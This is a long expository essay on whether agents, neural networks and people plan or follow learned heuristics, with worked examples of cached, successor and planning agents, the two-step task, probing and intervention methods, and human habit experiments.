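Some language models can also describe what they have learned. Plunkett (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, studied models further trained to give particular weights to the attributes of options when making decisions. The models could report these weights accurately. Training them to explain their decisions made the reports more accurate, and the improvement carried over to other complex decisions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes earlier work by Betley and colleagues in which a model trained on insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure" without being trained to describe its behaviour.

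These results show that learned skill is sometimes open to explicit reasoning, but they may not extend very far. Stating a few weights is much easier than stating everything a strong chess player knows about good positions. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small change to a model was enough to produce this kind of self-description, but that the internal representations behind it were specific to each subject. *Latent learning* (2025) suggests that knowledge stored in a network's parameters can stay tied to the task or format it was learned in, and that retrieving records of particular past experiences lets the network use what it learned more flexibly.

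Predictions take skill to use, too. In the simulator experiment by Qian and colleagues, most models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average at the game and robotics tasks with access to the simulator than without it. The models had trouble deciding when to simulate, interpreting the results and using them in their decisions. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may be different in current systems. But the result shows that access to good predictions isn't enough for an agent to plan well.

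### What training builds first

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations are already influencing behaviour. Suppose a network scores each action like this:

score = heuristic votes + w × planner's estimate

The weight w determines how much the planner affects the choice. Training usually changes each part of a network in proportion to how much a small change there would affect performance. If w is zero, changes to the planner don't affect the agent's actions, so training won't improve it. And training increases w only if the planner's estimates already help. Heuristics will therefore usually develop first, because even a crude one such as "approach food" can earn reward immediately, whereas a planner first needs a usable world model, a way to compare outcomes and a connection to the agent's actions.

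This argument is about the order of events, and planning can still develop later. If w is slightly above zero and the planner is slightly useful, each can improve the other. Bush and colleagues examined a Sokoban network that learned to plan through ordinary model-free training, so the obstacle can be overcome.

The rest of the premise is Ruthenis's argument that training won't discard the heuristics, because losing their knowledge would immediately lower performance. But as the planner improves, training can gradually shift influence to it by raising w, without performance ever falling, until the heuristics contribute very little. The premise therefore rules out only a sudden replacement, and Ruthenis expects a slow one.

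In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov gives another reason to expect trained networks to use heuristics. A network usually has a fixed amount of computation for each output, so any computation it uses for search can't go towards a better direct answer. Those who expect search reply that training favours compact solutions, and that one search procedure that works for many goals can be much more compact than a separate set of rules for each. Vendrov responds that ordinary training doesn't favour compactness strongly enough to make up for the extra computation.

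Millidge adds that a powerful search is hard to fit inside a single pass, which has a fixed length and no built-in way to branch. Some commenters doubt that anyone knows what a search requires. Language models can also carry information from one pass to the next through the text they write, so they don't have to fit a search into a single pass. The premise also applies only to planners that training has to discover. AlphaGo's programmers wrote its search, and developers can likewise write a search to run around a language model.

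### When thinking is worth its cost

Planning improves a decision only if it changes the choice, so its value depends on how likely a change is and how much the change would gain:

value of planning = probability that it changes the choice × average gain when it does − cost of thinking

An agent should plan when this value is positive. Suppose a driver can stop for one minute to study a map. On the usual way to work, the map has a 2% chance of revealing a better route, which would save 10 minutes on average. The expected saving is 0.2 minutes, so the driver should keep going. In an unfamiliar city, the driver's first guess has a 60% chance of being wrong, and correcting it would save 15 minutes on average. The expected saving is 9 minutes, so the driver should stop to study the map.

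High stakes can justify planning even in a familiar situation. Suppose the driver is taking the usual road to the airport, and there is again a 2% chance that checking the map would change the route. If the wrong route means missing a flight and losing five hours, checking saves an average of 6 minutes, so the driver should check.

The rule is hard to apply because the agent has to estimate the value of planning before it has planned. Using planning to make that estimate would raise the same question again, so at some point the agent has to rely on a method that takes less computation. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe plan-until-habit, a proposal in which an agent searches to a certain depth and uses cached values for everything beyond it. The agent searches further only if the extra information might change its choice enough to matter, which it also judges from the cached values. This judgment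 can be wrong when the world changes without warning. If a landslide has blocked the road to work beyond the next bend, the driver's estimate is still 2%, so the driver will not stop to check.

In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) apply a similar rule to language models. They define the benefit of a new plan as how much more future reward the model can expect from it than from the old plan. They weigh this against the text the model has to write, any delay, and the instability that results when a model keeps replacing one imperfect plan with another. They tested Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on a graph-search task and on Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. In both, the model did best when it planned at intervals, and worse when it planned before every action or never. In the graph task, planning at every step led to the most backtracking. More planning can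 therefore lower performance even without counting the computation it uses.

When told to plan only when necessary, the model tended to plan either always or never. Paglieri and colleagues then trained a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, first on examples that mixed planned and unplanned steps and then by reinforcement learning. It slightly outperformed the untrained 70-billion-parameter model in Crafter while writing 85% less text. When models were trained by reinforcement learning without the examples, one that was allowed to plan did worse than one that only chose actions. Models appear to need to learn when to plan, just as they need to learn the skills that planning uses.

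### The costs of heuristics

Heuristics take little computation to use, but learning them can take a lot of training. Millidge points out that a chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computation, while one that learns direct responses has to train on millions of games. Learned responses may also fail in unfamiliar situations where a planner with an accurate world model could still find a good action.

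A large collection of heuristics could also be slow to consult, which is one of Ruthenis's reasons for expecting a search to take over. With 1,000 rules, there are 499,500 pairs that might conflict, which slows an agent that reads its rules one at a time. But a neural network can apply thousands of learned rules in parallel in a single pass, so the objection is weak for heuristics built into a network.

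Some machines have plenty of time to think. A robot that is about to drop a glass can't wait for a plan, but a program playing chess by post can think for days. In Paglieri and colleagues' experiments, the game paused while the model thought, so there was no penalty for delay. Even with extra time, though, an agent can look only a little further ahead, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. A computer that is a thousand times faster can search only about two steps further if it has 20 options per step, or about six steps further if it already knows to ignore all but three of them.

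### Turning plans into heuristics

Amortisation suits an agent that keeps facing the same kind of problem. Millidge contrasts it with direct optimisation, in which the agent solves each new problem from scratch. If planning takes 363 units of computation per decision, a learned response takes 1, and learning it takes a million, then learning uses less computation in total after about 2,760 decisions.

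Developers of language models can have a model write sixteen answers to each question, score them with a second model and show the user the best one. Or they can use the scores to train the model so that its first answer is usually good. Training takes computation beforehand, but the trained model then writes only one answer per question instead of sixteen. A user who saw only the answers might not be able to tell which method produced them.

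Paglieri and colleagues saw possible signs of amortisation when they penalised their model for writing longer plans. With larger penalties, the model wrote less planning but performed almost as well. They suggest that it had begun to do the reasoning inside its network. That might mean it was still predicting consequences without writing them down, or that it had learned which actions its earlier plans usually led to. It might also have stopped writing plans that had never helped.

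Amortisation makes planning and heuristics harder to separate, because a heuristic can contain the results of thousands of earlier plans. But the two still differ in how the agent reaches its current decision. Suppose a new bridge shortens the drive to work. A driver who plans each trip from an updated map will use it at once, while a driver who once worked out the best route and now follows it automatically will keep taking the old route until something prompts a new plan.

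Many systems combine prediction with learned heuristics. In another experiment, Alrasheed and colleagues had a trained robot policy propose eight actions and used a world model to choose among them. The success rate across sixteen tasks rose from 65% to 77%. The policy narrowed the options, so the world model only had to compare a few likely outcomes. Millidge expects advanced AI systems to be hybrids that rely mostly on amortised responses, because these need much less computation, but considers this forecast highly uncertain.

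### How often an agent would plan

The premises about time and computation support the conclusion that an agent with limited amounts of both will act on heuristics in most familiar, low-stakes situations. The access premises support the further conclusion that even when it plans, its planning will depend on heuristics. But the share of decisions that an agent plans may be a poor measure of how much planning shapes its behaviour. Someone might spend a month planning a move to another town, then drive to work there by habit for ten years. Nearly all their choices at junctions are habitual, even though the plan determined which junctions they reach.

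Planning is more worthwhile when the stakes are high, because even a small chance of improving the decision can justify a lot of thought. But the agent has to recognise the stakes and have time to respond. Planning also makes sense in a new situation if the agent's world model is more reliable there than its heuristics, though novelty can make both less reliable. Suppose a driver in an unfamiliar city spends a minute checking a twenty-year-old map, and half the route changes based on it save 15 minutes while the other half lose 15. The average gain is zero, so the minute is wasted. Whether an agent should plan in a new situation therefore depends on which parts of its knowledge still apply there.

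## How can a test tell planning from learned heuristics?

Planning and well-trained heuristics usually lead to the same choices in familiar situations. To tell them apart with a behavioural test, researchers change one fact after training and observe the agent's first choice, before new successes and failures can retrain it.

### Changing a reward or a route

Suppose three agents have trained in the two corridors, with 10 in room A on the left and 5 in room B on the right, until their estimates settled. The cached agent has only its two numbers, now 10 and 5, and the planner has its map and the reward in each room. The third, a successor agent, also stores the rewards, but instead of a map it has a successor representation, which is a table of the places it can expect to reach after each action. To value an action, it multiplies each entry by the current reward in that place and adds the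 results:

value of left = 1 × 10 + 0 × 5 = 10

value of right = 0 × 10 + 1 × 5 = 5

All three agents go left. An experimenter then removes the reward from room A and carries each agent directly into the room, where it finds nothing. Back at the junction, the cached agent still values left at 10 and right at 5 because it hasn't walked down either corridor since the change, so it goes left. The successor agent now values left at 1 × 0 + 0 × 5 = 0 and right at 5, so it goes right. The planner predicts an empty room on the left and also goes right.

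In another test, the experimenter restores the original set-up, swaps the corridors' destinations and shows each agent a map. The planner updates its world model, predicts 5 on the left and 10 on the right, and goes right. The cached agent goes left because its numbers haven't changed. The successor agent also goes left, because it updates its table only by making journeys, so the table still has the left corridor leading to room A.

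| Agent | What it stores | Choice after room A empties | Choice after the corridors swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached | The value of each action | Left | Left |
| Successor | Where each action eventually leads, and the reward in each place | Right | Left |
| Planner | Where each single step leads, and the reward in each place | Right | Right |

A test that provides a map may favour agents that can read maps. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) simulated a test without one in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*. An agent learned a path through a maze to a reward. The simulation then put it repeatedly beside a new barrier until it had learned that it could not get through. The successor agent corrected the table's entries for that spot but not for places further back, so from the start of the maze it still headed for the barrier.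 A planner can work out from the individual steps that the old path is blocked and take a detour at once.

The three agents differ in how much of one calculation they do in advance. *Reward Bases* sets the calculation out as follows:

V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r = Mr

Here r lists the reward in each place, T gives the chance of moving from each place to each other place in one step under the agent's usual behaviour, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. I is the identity matrix, which stands for the place where the agent is now. The cached agent stores V. The successor agent stores M and the rewards, so it only has to multiply them. The planner stores T and r, and does the whole calculation when it chooses. If γ is 0.9 and the agent is certain to pass through a place once, two steps from now, that place's entry in M is 0.9² = 0.81. Because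 M assumes the agent's usual behaviour, it may be a poor guide when a reward appears down a passage the agent rarely takes.

Emptying room A is a form of outcome devaluation, a test that makes an outcome worthless after training and checks whether the agent still acts to get it. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the standard version for animals. An animal learns to press two levers, each for pellets of a different flavour. The experimenter then pairs one flavour with illness, away from the levers. When the animal returns to the levers, they no longer deliver pellets, so it cannot learn during the test that one lever has become a bad choice. If it avoids only the lever for the flavour paired with illness, it must know which lever produces which pellet. An animal that had lost its appetite would press both levers less. If it presses both equally,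 the experimenter still has to check that it refuses those pellets when it can eat them freely, since a planner that still liked them would also press both levers.

An animal that passes has shown that its choice depends on what the outcome is worth now, but not that it works out the outcome step by step, because a successor table would be enough. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes an experiment in which people learned where their choices led before they were told what the outcomes were worth. The review attributes correct first choices to model-based control, but an agent using a successor table would make them too. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* uses a design that can distinguish step-by-step planning from the use of a successor table. People learn two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward. They then see the sequences again from the second picture onwards,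 with either the rewards or the third pictures swapped. Finally, they choose between the two opening pictures. Someone using a successor table should adjust to swapped rewards better than to swapped pictures.

Even an agent that passes both tests may not be planning at the time of the choice. Russek and colleagues discuss Dyna, in which an agent uses spare time to update its cached values from imagined or remembered experience. After finding room A empty, such an agent could imagine walking left, lower its value for that action, and later choose by comparing two cached values. It would have used a world model before the choice, but not while making it. An experimenter can check for this by leaving no spare time between the change and the test. The Dyna agent would then act on its old values, while a planner with enough time at the junction would still switch.

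### The two-step task

A devaluation test yields few useful choices because the agent soon learns about the change directly. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a task that repeats a similar test on every trial. A person first chooses between two symbols. Each symbol leads to its own second stage 70% of the time (a common transition) and to the other symbol's second stage 30% of the time (a rare transition). There, the person chooses between two more symbols and may win money. The chances of winning drift between 25% and 75%, so the person has to keep learning.

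A simplified version uses the two corridors. The left corridor now leads to room A 70% of the time and to room B 30% of the time, and the right corridor does the reverse. Each room has one box, which contains either a reward of 1 or nothing. Suppose all the agents' estimates start at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.5. An agent goes left, happens to arrive in room B and finds a reward.

If it is a cached agent, it raises its value for left from 0.5 to 0.75 and leaves right at 0.5. If it is a planner, it raises its estimate for room B to 0.75 and then works out the value of each corridor:

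left = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

right = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

The cached agent now favours left because going left led to a reward, while the planner favours right because that is the better way to get back to room B.

Real choices are noisy, so researchers usually assume that a larger difference in value makes the better option more likely but not certain:

probability of going left again = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of left − value of right)))

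The number β sets how closely choices follow the values. If β is 5, the two agents go left again with these probabilities:

| What happened after going left | Cached agent | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 78% | 62% |
| Rare transition, reward | 78% | 38% |
| Common transition, no reward | 22% | 38% |
| Rare transition, no reward | 22% | 62% |

The cached agent's behaviour depends only on whether it found a reward. For the planner, a rare transition reverses the effect of the reward.

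A person might combine both kinds of value. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, give the usual equation for the first choice:

Q_net = w × Q_MB + (1 − w) × Q_MF

Q_MB is the planner's value for an action, Q_MF is the cached value, and w is the weight on planning, from 0 to 1. In the example, a w of 0.5 gives left a value of 0.6625 and right a value of 0.5875, so the agent goes left again 59% of the time. It favours right only if w is above about 0.71. Researchers estimate w, the learning rate and β together by finding the values that make a person's choices most probable.

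A person who can plan may still have a low w, because the original task gives them no financial reason to plan. When Akam and colleagues simulated it, the best planner won on 55.7% of trials and the best cached agent on 55.8%. Kool and colleagues also found no benefit from planning across a wide range of settings. Planning did help in another version that Akam and colleagues simulated, with 80% common transitions, one option at each second stage, and reward probabilities of 80% and 20% that swapped from time to time. In that version, the planner won on 64.9% of trials and the cached agent on 59.4%.

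The estimate also depends on which strategies the researchers compare. *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues, 2025) fitted the choices of 23 people with models that plan, value information about the options and tend to repeat earlier choices. These models fit better than the mixture of planning and cached values. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite equations to predict people's choices in the task. Equations that started from cached values alone eventually predicted new people's choices as well as equations that started from the mixture, and the best equation that started from cached values still contained no planning. A good fit to the mixture is therefore weak evidence that a person was planning.

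### Rules that imitate planning

The most serious problem for the two-step task is that learned rules can produce the planner's pattern. Akam and colleagues simulated an agent that treats the place where it last found a reward, or failed to find one, as a cue. In the corridors, it would learn four rules:

- after a reward in room A, go left
- after a reward in room B, go right
- after no reward in room A, go right
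- after no reward in room B, go left

These are ordinary heuristics that an agent can acquire through model-free learning alone. An agent that follows them never predicts where a corridor leads, but after going left and finding a reward in room B, it switches to the right-hand corridor, as the planner tends to.

A test can distinguish a planner, whose estimates reflect many earlier trials, from an agent that responds only to the previous trial. But Akam and colleagues also simulated an agent that keeps a running estimate of which room is currently better. Suppose the better room gives a reward 80% of the time and the worse one 20%, and the agent starts out undecided. One reward in room B raises its estimated probability that B is better to 80%, and a second raises it to about 94%, ignoring the small chance that the rooms have swapped in between. The agent then follows a fixed rule of going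 right when B is probably better and left when A is. It earned rewards about as often as the planner, and its choices looked very similar over many trials. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart only by fitting a full model of each strategy to the choices.

A plain cached agent can appear to plan in the simplified task because the strength of its preference is correlated with the results of its trials. When it strongly prefers one corridor, that corridor is usually the better one. There, common transitions more often end in a reward and rare ones more often end without one. Trials with these results therefore tend to begin with a strong preference, so the agent is likely to repeat its choice whatever it has just learned. Akam and colleagues removed this effect by including in the analysis whether each choice was the better one.

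Early work on neural networks ran into the same difficulty. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) reports an experiment with a recurrent network, whose internal activity carries over from one step to the next. The network was trained with a model-free method but showed the planner's pattern on a version of the two-step task. The better second stage varied between runs, but the transition probabilities never changed, so the network could have learned which first choice to make once it knew which second stage was better. The paper notes that its result has other interpretations. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) based a theory of the brain on networks of this kind. They showed that such a network can keep learning after its connections are fixed, because its activity tracks recent rewards. Its behaviour can therefore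 adapt quickly without new training, but this need not involve planning. Li (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, later trained recurrent networks on the task and found that their choice probabilities matched the strategy of tracking the better second stage, not planning.

Language models raise a further problem, because they may have read about the test. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) gave GPT-3 the two-step task as text and inferred from its choices that it used a "deliberate model-based approach". But GPT-3 could have made similar choices by following simple rules about where the last reward appeared, or by imitating published descriptions of the task. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) raises the same concern about psychiatric tests, because a language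 model can give the expected answers by extrapolating from text about how people respond.

One remedy is to change the transitions as well as the rewards. The task in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* occasionally swaps the common and rare transitions. A rule such as "after a reward in room B, go right" then stops working. But an agent that experiences many reversals could learn a larger set of rules that also accounts for which way the corridors currently run. A stronger test uses a kind of change that never occurred in training and counts only the first choice after it. This is practical for a small network whose whole training history is known, but much harder for a language model trained on a large share of all published text.

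### Looking inside the agent

With a neural network, researchers can also examine the computation directly. They can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a piece of information from the network's internal activity. Suppose the corridors' destinations vary from run to run and the agent sees a map at the start of each. A researcher records the network's activity at the junction, trains a probe to predict which room the left corridor leads to, and tests it on new runs. If the destinations never varied, the probe might only be detecting that the agent was about to turn left. To find evidence that the agent compares options, the researcher also needs to read out the destination of the corridor the agent rejects.

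A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the agent may not use it. A network could represent both destinations and still choose by the colour of the doors. A complex probe might also compute the destinations itself from map information in the network's activations, even if the network never computed them. Researchers can reduce this risk by keeping the probe simple and checking that it does worse on the raw map or on an untrained network.

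To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers change its internal activity and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Schulz and Scheuber compare this causal intervention to an experimental lesion in an animal. In the original set-up, a researcher could edit the activity so that it represents the left corridor as leading to room B and the right one as leading to room A. A planner should then go right. But the edit might simply have activated the command to turn right, so the researcher repeats it after room A's reward has fallen to 0. The edited planner should now go left, because its activity represents that corridor as leading to room B, where the reward is 5, whereas an agent whose turning command had been activated would go right again.

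If the predicted changes occur, the represented destinations affect the choice. But the successor agent would respond the same way to edits of its table, so the result does not show whether the network worked out the destinations at the junction or looked them up. Edits can also change a network's behaviour just by pushing it into a state that never occurs naturally, so random edits of the same size are needed for comparison. If editing the destinations does not change the choice, that is only weak evidence against planning, because the network may hold the same information somewhere else.

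Researchers can also let the network compute for longer before it acts, without giving it new information. A planner that can use the time to look further ahead should make better choices, especially when the best first move depends on events many steps later. An agent that compares two cached numbers would not benefit. But improvement does not prove planning, because extra computation may also help a network recognise its current situation, and in Hanna and Corrado's model, thinking steps can be useful without being predictions. A planner that always looks exactly three steps ahead would not improve, so a lack of improvement does not rule out planning. The evidence for planning is stronger if a probe shows the network's plan improving during the extra steps, and if restoring the earlier plan makes the agent return to its earlier choice.

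## Do people plan or follow learned heuristics?

People do both, often within a single decision. They can usually change their behaviour as soon as they learn that an outcome has lost its value, and they look several steps ahead in games and mazes. But they rely on well-practised responses when they have to act quickly, and when they plan, they consider only a small part of what could happen. How much planning and heuristics each contribute is harder to establish, because one of the best-known findings has failed to replicate and another may have a different explanation.

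### Habits in rats

The classic evidence for habits comes from outcome devaluation experiments in rats. In this research, a habit is a learned heuristic that links a situation to a response and has been strengthened by repetition. Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed if it changes when the outcome loses its value.

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes how Adams and Dickinson developed the test with hungry rats that pressed a lever for food pellets. After moderate training, rats that no longer wanted the pellets pressed less than rats that still did. After extensive training, rats kept pressing even when they no longer wanted the pellets. The usual explanation is that a goal-directed system and a habit system both control behaviour, and repetition shifts control towards habit.

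Long training alone does not always produce a habit. The experiments in which it did gave rats only one response and one outcome. Rats are also more likely to ignore devaluation after training on an interval schedule than on a ratio schedule. On an interval schedule, the next pellet becomes available only after some time has passed, so pressing faster brings little extra food. On a ratio schedule, more presses bring more pellets. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, found that rats overtrained on ratio schedules remained goal-directed and even appeared to become more so.

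### Attempts to overtrain people

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported that people also form habits after long training. Participants lay in a brain scanner and pressed keys to earn two snacks, each signalled by its own abstract picture. Sixteen people trained for one day and fifteen for three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing.

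De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the same shift in five experiments, the last two of which closely copied Tricomi's:

| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
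| Press a key for snacks (New York) | 64 | 1 day | 3 days |
| Press a key for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | 1 day | 3 days |

None of the five experiments showed that longer training made people more habitual. In the first, the researchers disconnected the electrodes from one wrist. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74%, and responses to the other signal fell by 2%. The amount of training made no clear difference. In the New York experiment, the three-day group had pressed the keys about 8,600 times on average and the one-day group about 1,900 times, but both cut back on the unwanted snack to a similar extent. In the noise experiment, the group with 48 trials per signal showed one hint of a habit, but the group with 96 trials did not.

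Pool and colleagues, working in several laboratories, and Gera and colleagues also found no effect of longer training. But many of their participants, in both the short and long training groups, had not cut back on the unwanted snack at all. Both teams suggested that a single day of training had been enough to form habits.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, propose the simpler explanation that many of these people still wanted the snack. They might have planned to eat it later, or stopped eating before they were full because they felt self-conscious. To test this, the researchers had 107 students press keys for pictures of diamonds and gold bars, both worth money, and then announced that gold would now cost them money. Seventy-one of the students clearly changed their behaviour. The share was 56% after one day of training and 77% after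 three days, so longer training went with more flexibility.

The students who changed their behaviour least also tended to rate gold and diamonds more alike (a correlation of 0.32). The snack data from Pool and Gera showed the same pattern more weakly (correlations of 0.20 and 0.28). Failed devaluation therefore probably explains some of the apparent habits, but these correlations leave much of the variation unexplained. An announcement about losing money also gives people a good reason to think before they press. The experiment shows that people can override whatever habit they have formed, but the habit may still be there.

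In another test, the reward keeps its value but the response now prevents it. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report that this "degraded contingency test" fails to detect habit induction in humans.

### Habits under time pressure

If people normally override their habits, the habits should show when there is no time to override them. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes how Hardwick and colleagues tested this. People learned which of four keys to press for each of four pictures. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, and the other stopped once they had learned the keys, after about 40 trials. The researchers then swapped the correct keys for two of the pictures. When people had to respond very quickly, the group with more practice pressed the old keys more often. When they had more than 600 milliseconds,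 the groups did not differ.

*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* found a similar pattern when people had to switch between two sets of learned responses. Overtraining biased them towards the more practised set when they responded in about 0.5 to 1 second, but the bias had largely gone when they took 2.5 to 3 seconds. A general weakness in goal-directed control cannot explain the bias, because the same people could respond flexibly when they took longer.

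Time pressure has a much smaller effect in devaluation tests. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) trained people for 1,440 trials over six days to contact fictional organisations by phone or by bike. Each organisation led to one of two outcomes, meeting people or seeing nature. For 28 participants, the researchers then reversed the correct response for two of the organisations. These participants often gave the old response when they had 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare, and did so 28 percentage points less often when they had more than 1.1 seconds.

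The other 29 participants learned that one of the outcomes had become worthless and that they should stop responding to the organisations that led to it. They correctly withheld a response on about 83% of these trials even with the least time, and did no better with more. Being rushed made people less likely to respond at all, which could hide a habit. After allowing for this, Rafei and colleagues found that extra time reduced habitual responses slightly, by about 0.06 on an index, compared with 0.41 in the reversal test. People with poorer memory of which organisation led to which outcome also tended to make more errors, so some apparent habits may have been failures of memory.

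The reversal experiments are good evidence that practised responses become available quickly and that people can suppress them when they have more time. They are weaker evidence that the slower, more flexible responses come from planning, because someone can give the new response by following a remembered rule, such as "press the left key for this picture", without predicting any outcome.

### The two-step task and its instructions

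Researchers have relied heavily on the two-step task to study how people balance planning and cached values. When Daw, Gershman and colleagues gave it to 17 people in 2011, the participants' choices fell between the patterns expected from planning alone and from cached values alone. Overall, a reward made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect was weaker after a rare transition. In the equation that mixes the two strategies, the median weight on planning was about 0.39.

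Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) challenged this interpretation in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*. They explained the task more fully and gave the transitions a story. In one version, a magic carpet usually flew to a particular mountain, but the wind sometimes blew it to another one. With these instructions, people chose mostly as planners would, with little or no sign of simple cached values. They also showed that someone who plans with a mistaken idea of the task can appear to be mixing planning with cached values.

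The two corridors show how this could happen. A planner goes left, arrives in room B by a rare transition, and finds a reward there. It now values room B at 0.75 and room A at 0.5. With the correct map, it would go right next time. But suppose it takes the surprise as a sign that the corridors have swapped destinations. It then works out:

left = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

right = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

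A planner that makes this mistake goes left again, as an agent with cached values would. If only some participants make it, the group's average will look like a mixture of planning and cached values, even though everyone is planning.

Garrido-Pérez and colleagues used data from the magic-carpet version of the task, and their planning models fitted the choices of about nine in ten participants better than the mixture did. In an earlier comparison they cite, models of this kind did better than the mixture in two of four datasets and about equally well in the other two. The case against cached values is therefore strong for people who understand the task well, but less clear for the many studies that used other instructions.

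Some people who can plan also show no sign of it in the two-step task. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* compared 30 people with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, 19 people with damage elsewhere, and 20 healthy people. None of the groups showed evidence of planning in the two-step task. But in the board game four-in-a-row, which is more complex, the first group planned worse than the others, looking less far ahead and tending to overlook relevant information.

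Brain recordings provide more direct evidence that people and animals simulate outcomes. According to the review by Kuperwajs and colleagues, the routes a rat's hippocampus represents at a fork in a maze closely match the route the rat then takes. In people, researchers have detected rapid sequences with 40 to 200 milliseconds between steps, and a slower process at about 800 milliseconds per step that may be closer to conscious planning. Some of this simulation happens when a reward arrives or during rest, before the next choice. A person could then choose using cached values that the simulation has already updated, as a Dyna agent does.

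### How planning and habit share control

In the 2005 paper that contrasted caching with tree search, Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain uses whichever system gives the more certain estimate of an action's value. A planner can make good use of a few observations, but its calculations always contain some error. Cached values need more experience, but can eventually become very reliable. Suppose that after n runs through the corridors, the variance of each system's estimate (a measure of its uncertainty) is:

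cached values: 100 / n

planner: 10 / n + 4

After five runs, the variance is 20 for the cached values and 6 for the planner, so the planner is in control. The cached values take over at run 23, and after 50 runs their variance is 2 and the planner's is 4.2. This accounts for the shift Adams and Dickinson saw in rats. It fits the human overtraining experiments less well, unless people plan such simple tasks with so few errors that habits never become more reliable.

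Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017) argued in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* that people also weigh the benefit of planning against the mental effort it takes. In a version of the two-step task where planning earned more points, people planned more when the researchers multiplied the points at stake. In the original version, where planning brings no advantage, higher stakes made no difference. Certainty alone can't explain this result, because multiplying the reward doesn't make either system's estimates more accurate. The two proposals are compatible, since an agent that is uncertain about its cached values has one reason to expect planning to help.

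A third proposal removes values from habits altogether. In *Habits Without Values* (2019), Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig suggest that a habit grows stronger each time someone repeats an action in the same situation, whether or not it brings a reward. For the action the person takes, the rule is:

new strength = old strength + α × (1 − old strength)

The strengths of the alternatives shrink towards zero. If α is 0.1 and an agent goes left ten times, the habit of going left grows from 0 to about 0.65. If the experimenter then empties room A and keeps sending the agent left, its cached value for left would fall with every visit, but its habit would keep strengthening. In this theory, only a separate goal-directed system evaluates actions, and it competes with the habits for control.

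The planning models that Garrido-Pérez and colleagues tested offer some support for the theory, because they combine planning with a tendency to repeat the first choice regardless of whether it was rewarded. But a tendency to repeat recent choices during one laboratory session could differ from a habit built up over years. The theory is most useful as a reminder that people can have strong habits without cached values for their actions, so evidence against cached values is not evidence against habits.

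### What people do when they plan

When people plan, they leave most possible futures unexplored. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants moved through a network of locations, gaining or losing money at each step. The best routes sometimes began with a large loss. People looked ahead along several branches but tended to drop unpromising ones, and they broke the problem into smaller parts. In a faster task, people traced a path through a grid of discs that scrolled down a screen, earning more for larger discs. They planned several steps ahead. To save effort, they preferred to look less far ahead or update their plans less often rather than make each calculation less precise.

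*Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (Callaway et al., 2022) studied how people search through possibilities when they plan. Participants chose a route through a branching diagram whose gains and losses were hidden until clicked, so the clicks showed which possibilities each person considered and in what order. Simple search rules, such as always exploring the most promising route first, worked well under some reward structures and badly under others. People adapted their search to the reward structure, broadly as an ideal planner would when weighing the benefit of more thinking against the effort, but they departed from this ideal in systematic ways. Planning in the head may work differently from planning by clicking, which spares people the effort of remembering what they have found.

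People also simplify the problem before they search it. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people choose which details to include by a trade-off:

value of a simplified map = success of the resulting plan in the real maze − number of obstacles on the map

Suppose that noticing one obstacle would save eight steps and noticing another would save half a step. If thinking about each obstacle takes as much effort as one step, the best map includes only the first obstacle.

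In the first experiment, 161 people navigated 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles. They then rated how aware they had been of every obstacle, and gave higher ratings to those the formula predicted they would include. To test whether these were just the obstacles closest to their path, the researchers designed mazes in which some obstacles mattered for choosing a route but were far from the best route. After each maze, 78 people had to say which of two places had contained an obstacle, and the formula also predicted how accurate they were.

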